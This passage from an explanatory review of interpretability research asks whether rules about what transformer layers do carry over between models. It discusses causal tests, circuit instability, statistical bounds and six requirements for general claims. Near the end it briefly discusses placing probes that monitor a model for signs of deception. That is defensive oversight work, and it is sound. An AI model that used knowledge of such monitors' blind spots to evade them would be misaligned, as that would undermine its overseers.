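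This explanation is plausible, but handling both kinds of input can't be the whole cause, because DPLM2 also handles sequence and structure, and its late layers were the weak ones. DPLM2 started from a model trained only on sequences and uses one vocabulary and one output matrix for both kinds of input, while ESM3 has separate vocabularies and output matrices. Any of these differences might matter, and nobody has trained versions of ESM3 that vary them one at a time.

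### Normalization, experts, state-space layers and loops

*Mix-LN* still provides the cleanest evidence that a model's design can change where layer roles occur. In its comparison, changing only the normalization moved the redundant layers towards the early part of the model. A rule about weak late layers should therefore specify the type of normalization.

Mixture-of-experts designs may also keep more layers in use. In the ProGen2 family of protein models, late layers grew weaker as the models got larger, but this didn't happen in ProGen3, which uses mixture-of-experts. The two families also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of language models by Muhtar and colleagues.

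In hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers, one attention layer might be enough for induction, as it was in the models with mixed keys. A state-space layer carries information forward from one token to the next, so one placed before the first attention layer could supply information about the previous token. This is only a prediction from the mechanism found in toy models, and the work on recall in Mamba doesn't test it because Mamba has no attention layers.

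A layer's position is ambiguous in looped models, which run the same layers several times. "Layer 3" could mean the third layer on its first pass or its fourth, and its input differs each time. In the 8-layer model whose two halves shared weights, for example, the second lookup still came after the first, but the same layers could perform both.

### Letting each layer choose its input

Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, changed the wiring between layers. In their model, Every Layer Counts BERT, a layer doesn't receive the plain sum of all earlier outputs. Each layer n learns how much weight α to give each one:

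```
inputₙ = Σ αᵢ,ₙ · outputᵢ     (i = 0 … n − 1, weights adding up to 1)
```

The researchers examined the learned weights in a 12-layer version whose weights all started equal. This version rescaled every output to the same length, which made the weights comparable. The first five layers relied heavily on the token vectors (output 0). Layers 6–10 gave almost no weight to the token vectors or the first three layers, and drew mostly on the three layers just below them and on layers 4 and 5. The last layer gave the token vectors its third-highest weight.

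Charpentier and Samuel suggest that the first five layers handle surface information, the next five handle more linguistic features, and the last layer recovers surface details it needs to predict a word. This resembles the order that Jawahar and colleagues found in BERT. But Charpentier and Samuel based their interpretation only on the weights, which show where a layer gets its input and not what it does with it. They didn't test the interpretation with probes or by removing layers.

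The new wiring also made little difference on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The main version of the model scored 85.3, and the same design with ordinary wiring scored 85.8. Two models can therefore be about equally good at grammar even if their layers pass information to each other quite differently.

### Order travels better than location

Claims about the order of steps held in the new models that researchers have tested, including the Pythia models for the circuit that picks out a name. This is partly because such claims are easier to satisfy. If one step uses the result of another, the transformer's design guarantees that the step using the result comes later, so the main finding is that the model uses that result. Researchers have to intervene on the model to show this, because it may reach the same answer in another way.

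Induction heads do not stay at a fixed layer number across models. Relative depth is a rough guide to where a function sits. It works well for copies of one design and loosely for similar language models, but it can fail when the design changes, as it did in ESM3 and the models with different normalization. Someone looking for induction heads in a new model of the standard design can rule out the first layer, and the lower half is a good place to start, but they will still have to test the heads.

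## What evidence should a general claim about layers have to meet?

Most of the popular rules about layers are about where in a model a step happens, and the location of steps has carried over between models less well than their order. How much evidence such a rule needs depends partly on its use. A rule that is sometimes wrong can still help a researcher decide which layer to try first, but it isn't reliable enough for a company that monitors only one layer for signs of deception.

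Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some accept a pattern that recurs in many models, while others accept only experiments that change a model's activations. Still others think a whole layer is too coarse a unit, and claims should be about attention heads, directions in the activations or token positions.

### A pattern that keeps recurring

The best argument for relying on regularities is that mistakes often waste little time. A developer who believes that probes work best in the middle layers will try a few of those first, and will soon find out if the rule is wrong for that model. The developer can use the rule this way without knowing why it works.

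Some patterns do hold across models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how much a model's active features overlap between related sentences, such as sentences with the same meaning. Plotted against relative depth, the overlap curves had the same order and shape in Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B. Llama 3.1 8B also showed this order and shape, although its overlap was lower and its features came from a differently trained tool.

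However, interpretability methods can find patterns in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Activations in some layers correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success.

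The correlations would disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, but a network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words reviewers use for praise. A pattern found in many trained models could therefore come from the text and the architecture rather than from training.

The obvious way to check whether training produced a result is to run the same analysis on copies of the model with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a result below the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/(20 + 1), or about 0.048. Someone who only wants to find a layer where a property is readable may not care whether it came from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because that work is meant to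 generate hypotheses.

### Changing the model as well as reading it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the case for causal evidence. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions are:

1. Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? A probe can answer this, and a good score shows that refusal is decodable there.
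2. Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Patching or steering can answer this for the prompts tested, but not for new kinds of prompt.
3. Would a particular change have made the model refuse on this particular occasion? This also requires assumptions about what else stays fixed.

Answering one question doesn't settle the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to be stronger than the evidence allowed. They acknowledge that this figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". But rules about layers rely heavily on such verbs, as when they say that layers "process" syntax or "store" facts.

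They also answer the argument from usefulness. Success on a test task carries over to the real task only if the test ruled out other explanations for that success. A probe that relies on a coincidence in its training data will pass the test but fail on the real task.

*Amnesic Probing* was an early attempt to add a causal check to probes on BERT. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

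The check also showed that, even within one model, BERT, the layers where part-of-speech information matters most depend on whether the model can see the word in question. When the word was visible, removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, a loss of 41 points, whereas the pipeline view had placed part of speech early. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, the information mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12.

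The controls in that study turned out to be as important as the intervention. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing some properties used up most of them. Word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
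| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing dependency labels caused the largest drop, 87 points, but removing random directions caused a drop of 82. Almost any removal of that size would have badly damaged the model, so this row provides very little evidence about dependency labels. The evidence for part of speech is much stronger.

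A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), reports a more serious problem with the original removal method. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than using that method to remove the property. This didn't happen with two more precise methods, so the problem was the original method's imprecision rather than the idea behind the check.

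### Needed, but for what?

A causal result can pass the usual controls and still suggest the wrong conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3 0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in layers 14 and 21 that had a large effect when set to zero. Zeroing them together reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

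When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same whichever country the question was about. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons held knowledge about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm.

Skipping or zeroing a whole layer has the same weakness, because the layer might supply something every answer needs. Swapping in activations from a different question helps show whether the layer carries information specific to the original question.

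Requiring causal evidence is a good rule for claims about what a model uses, but the intervention also has to match the claim. Tracing and editing are both causal methods, yet for facts in GPT-J, tracing results barely predicted how well editing worked.

### Are layers the wrong unit?

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, argues that full layers have "little explanatory power" because each one encodes many features and plays many causal roles. In the experiments on factual recall, for example, feed-forward blocks mattered at the end of the subject and attention mattered at the end of the prompt. If a claim about a layer doesn't specify the token position and the component, it omits most of what those experiments found.

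The survey still recommends layers as a starting point, because there are few enough that even slow methods can cover them all. Among the smaller units, attention heads usually have several functions, and single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Directions can correspond more closely to single concepts, but there are infinitely many of them, so researchers generally have to train extra components to find them.

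Claims about smaller units, such as attention heads, also need careful tests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a head can matter for a behaviour, carry decodable information and have a reversible effect, yet not have the role researchers assign to it. To establish that role, researchers also need an intervention that tests it specifically.

Explanations based on smaller units may not be unique either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task.

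Yavuz found something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. To answer one question correctly with "Scar", the model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching in 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the main character made the model answer "Simba". Across the three models, this kind of patch reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of them, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to reverse it.

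Circuits also change with the details of the analysis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. When they redrew the examples at random from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, changing two settings of the analysis produced circuits for one task with an overlap of 0.086. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

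But different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, continuing a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) functionally tested a different set of circuits and found that they were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check for interchangeability in each case.

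This instability gives some support to using layers as the unit of analysis. Two circuits that share few connections can still lie at similar depths, and Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varied much less between retrained models than the heads did. A layer is a reasonable unit for deciding where to read or steer, but studying layers is a poor way to explain how the model gets its answer.

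### When do two models share a mechanism?

Any general claim also needs a standard for saying that two models do the same thing. Previous-token and induction heads illustrate the five kinds of similarity that Trott distinguishes:

| Correspondence | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same job | Both models have heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Positional | The same place in the stack | The heads are about halfway up in both |
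| Developmental | The same point in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | The same links to other parts | The heads use the output of a previous-token head |
| Configurational | The same arrangement of weights or activations | The heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum and the other four as further ways two models can agree or differ. The popular rules about layers are mostly positional claims.

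In his test of previous-token heads in Pythia models, he scored each head by the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

```
score = Σ attention(i, i − 1) / (n − 1)     (i = 2 … n)
```

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends to the previous token. He followed the scores through training, using sentences from ten English stories.

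The timing of these heads was far more consistent than their position. Their training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. But in the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, although the copies differed only in their random start. Using another measure of attention also changed Trott's results for position, but not for timing.

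The test covers only one simple kind of head in one family of models, and it shows where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if generalization is possible anywhere, it should be possible there. That makes the mixed result for position more worrying for rules about layers. Regular timing doesn't help someone choosing a layer in a finished model.

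### How much do five successes prove?

Suppose that a rule holds in every model a researcher tests. If the models are a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of all models in which it holds is:

```
lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)     (n = number of models tested)
```

With five models, the bound is about 0.55. If the rule held in only 55% of models, five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Five out of five is therefore compatible with a rule that fails in more than four models out of ten. A single failure also costs a lot:

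| Result | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 24 of 25 | 0.82 |
| 25 of 25 | 0.89 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

These figures are correct only if each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models in a family usually share a design and much of their training data, so a rule that holds in Qwen2.5 7B will probably hold in Qwen2.5 14B. If 25 models come from 10 families, and members of a family always agree, the researcher has only 10 separate results, and the bound falls from 0.89 to 0.74. If members agree only some of the time, the bound is between those two values.

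Even 0.74 is too high, because nobody samples models at random. Researchers choose models that they can download and afford to run, and often ones that earlier papers used. It is also unclear what population they would sample from, since "all transformers" could include models that nobody has trained yet. Trott points out that even the existing models don't represent the possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. The bound applies at best to models much like the ones tested.

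Research on syntax, for example, is heavily skewed toward BERT and English. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers, with a cut-off in July 2025. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is the only language in 69% of the papers. Only 13% compare models that read in both directions, as BERT does, with models that predict the next token, and only 19% use interventions.

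Among the 56 probing studies that reported a location, the strongest syntactic signal was most often in the middle layers. Many of those results come from closely related models tested on English, so they support a general rule less than their number suggests. Graichen and colleagues also found that papers differ in where they draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers. Of 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, but that share may be inflated because positive results are easier to publish.

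The public evidence doesn't cover the strongest current models. The companies that build them don't release the weights, so outsiders can't probe, patch or remove their layers. Researchers inside those companies could test general claims about layers on these models, but everyone else has to extrapolate from open models, which are usually smaller and weaker.

### Six requirements

A general claim about layers should meet six requirements, though not every use needs all of them.

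- *State the prediction before the test.* The reanalyses of BERT showed that two reasonable measures can give different orders for the same tasks, so a researcher who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find support. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a claim with a numerical threshold set in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form" when it misses.
- *Give a depth range that could be wrong.* Suppose that the best layers in five models fell at random depths. All five would land in a range covering two thirds of the stack 13% of the time, but in a range covering one fifth only 0.03% of the time.
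- *Test several families, and count families rather than models.* Ten sizes of one model can show that a rule survives scaling, but they can't show that it survives a change of design.
- *Include controls that match the method.* Probes need random labels or a network with random weights, removal needs random directions, and ablation needs activations from other inputs.
- *Run a causal test if the claim is about what the model uses or needs.* The test should change the specific content in question, since damage alone can't show what a layer was for.
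- *Report the failures.* If researchers publish only the models in which a rule held, "5 of 5" might really be 5 of 12.

Researchers can meet several of these requirements in one study. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares language models with image models, fixed its predictions before scoring new models and specified two depths in advance, the midpoint and the last layer. It reports the outcome of every prediction, including the failures. The files are public except for ten that the researchers have withheld for now. The study covers only eight language models, five of them sizes of BLOOMZ, so its evidence across model families is weaker.

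| Use of the rule | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Choosing where to start a search | A depth range and results from several families |
| Fixing the layer of a probe without a search | Also a prediction made in advance, controls and reported failures |
| Steering, editing or pruning at a fixed layer | All six, with the same kind of intervention as the causal test |
| Explaining what a layer does | All six, with a causal test of the specific content, and usually evidence about heads, directions or token positions |

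A probe that is only used to read information doesn't need a causal test, but it does need to work on the model in question. Developers who have the weights can search that model's layers and check the best one on fresh examples. For a deception monitor, they should run this search even if the general rule meets all six requirements, because a rule that holds in 89% of models fails in about one in nine.
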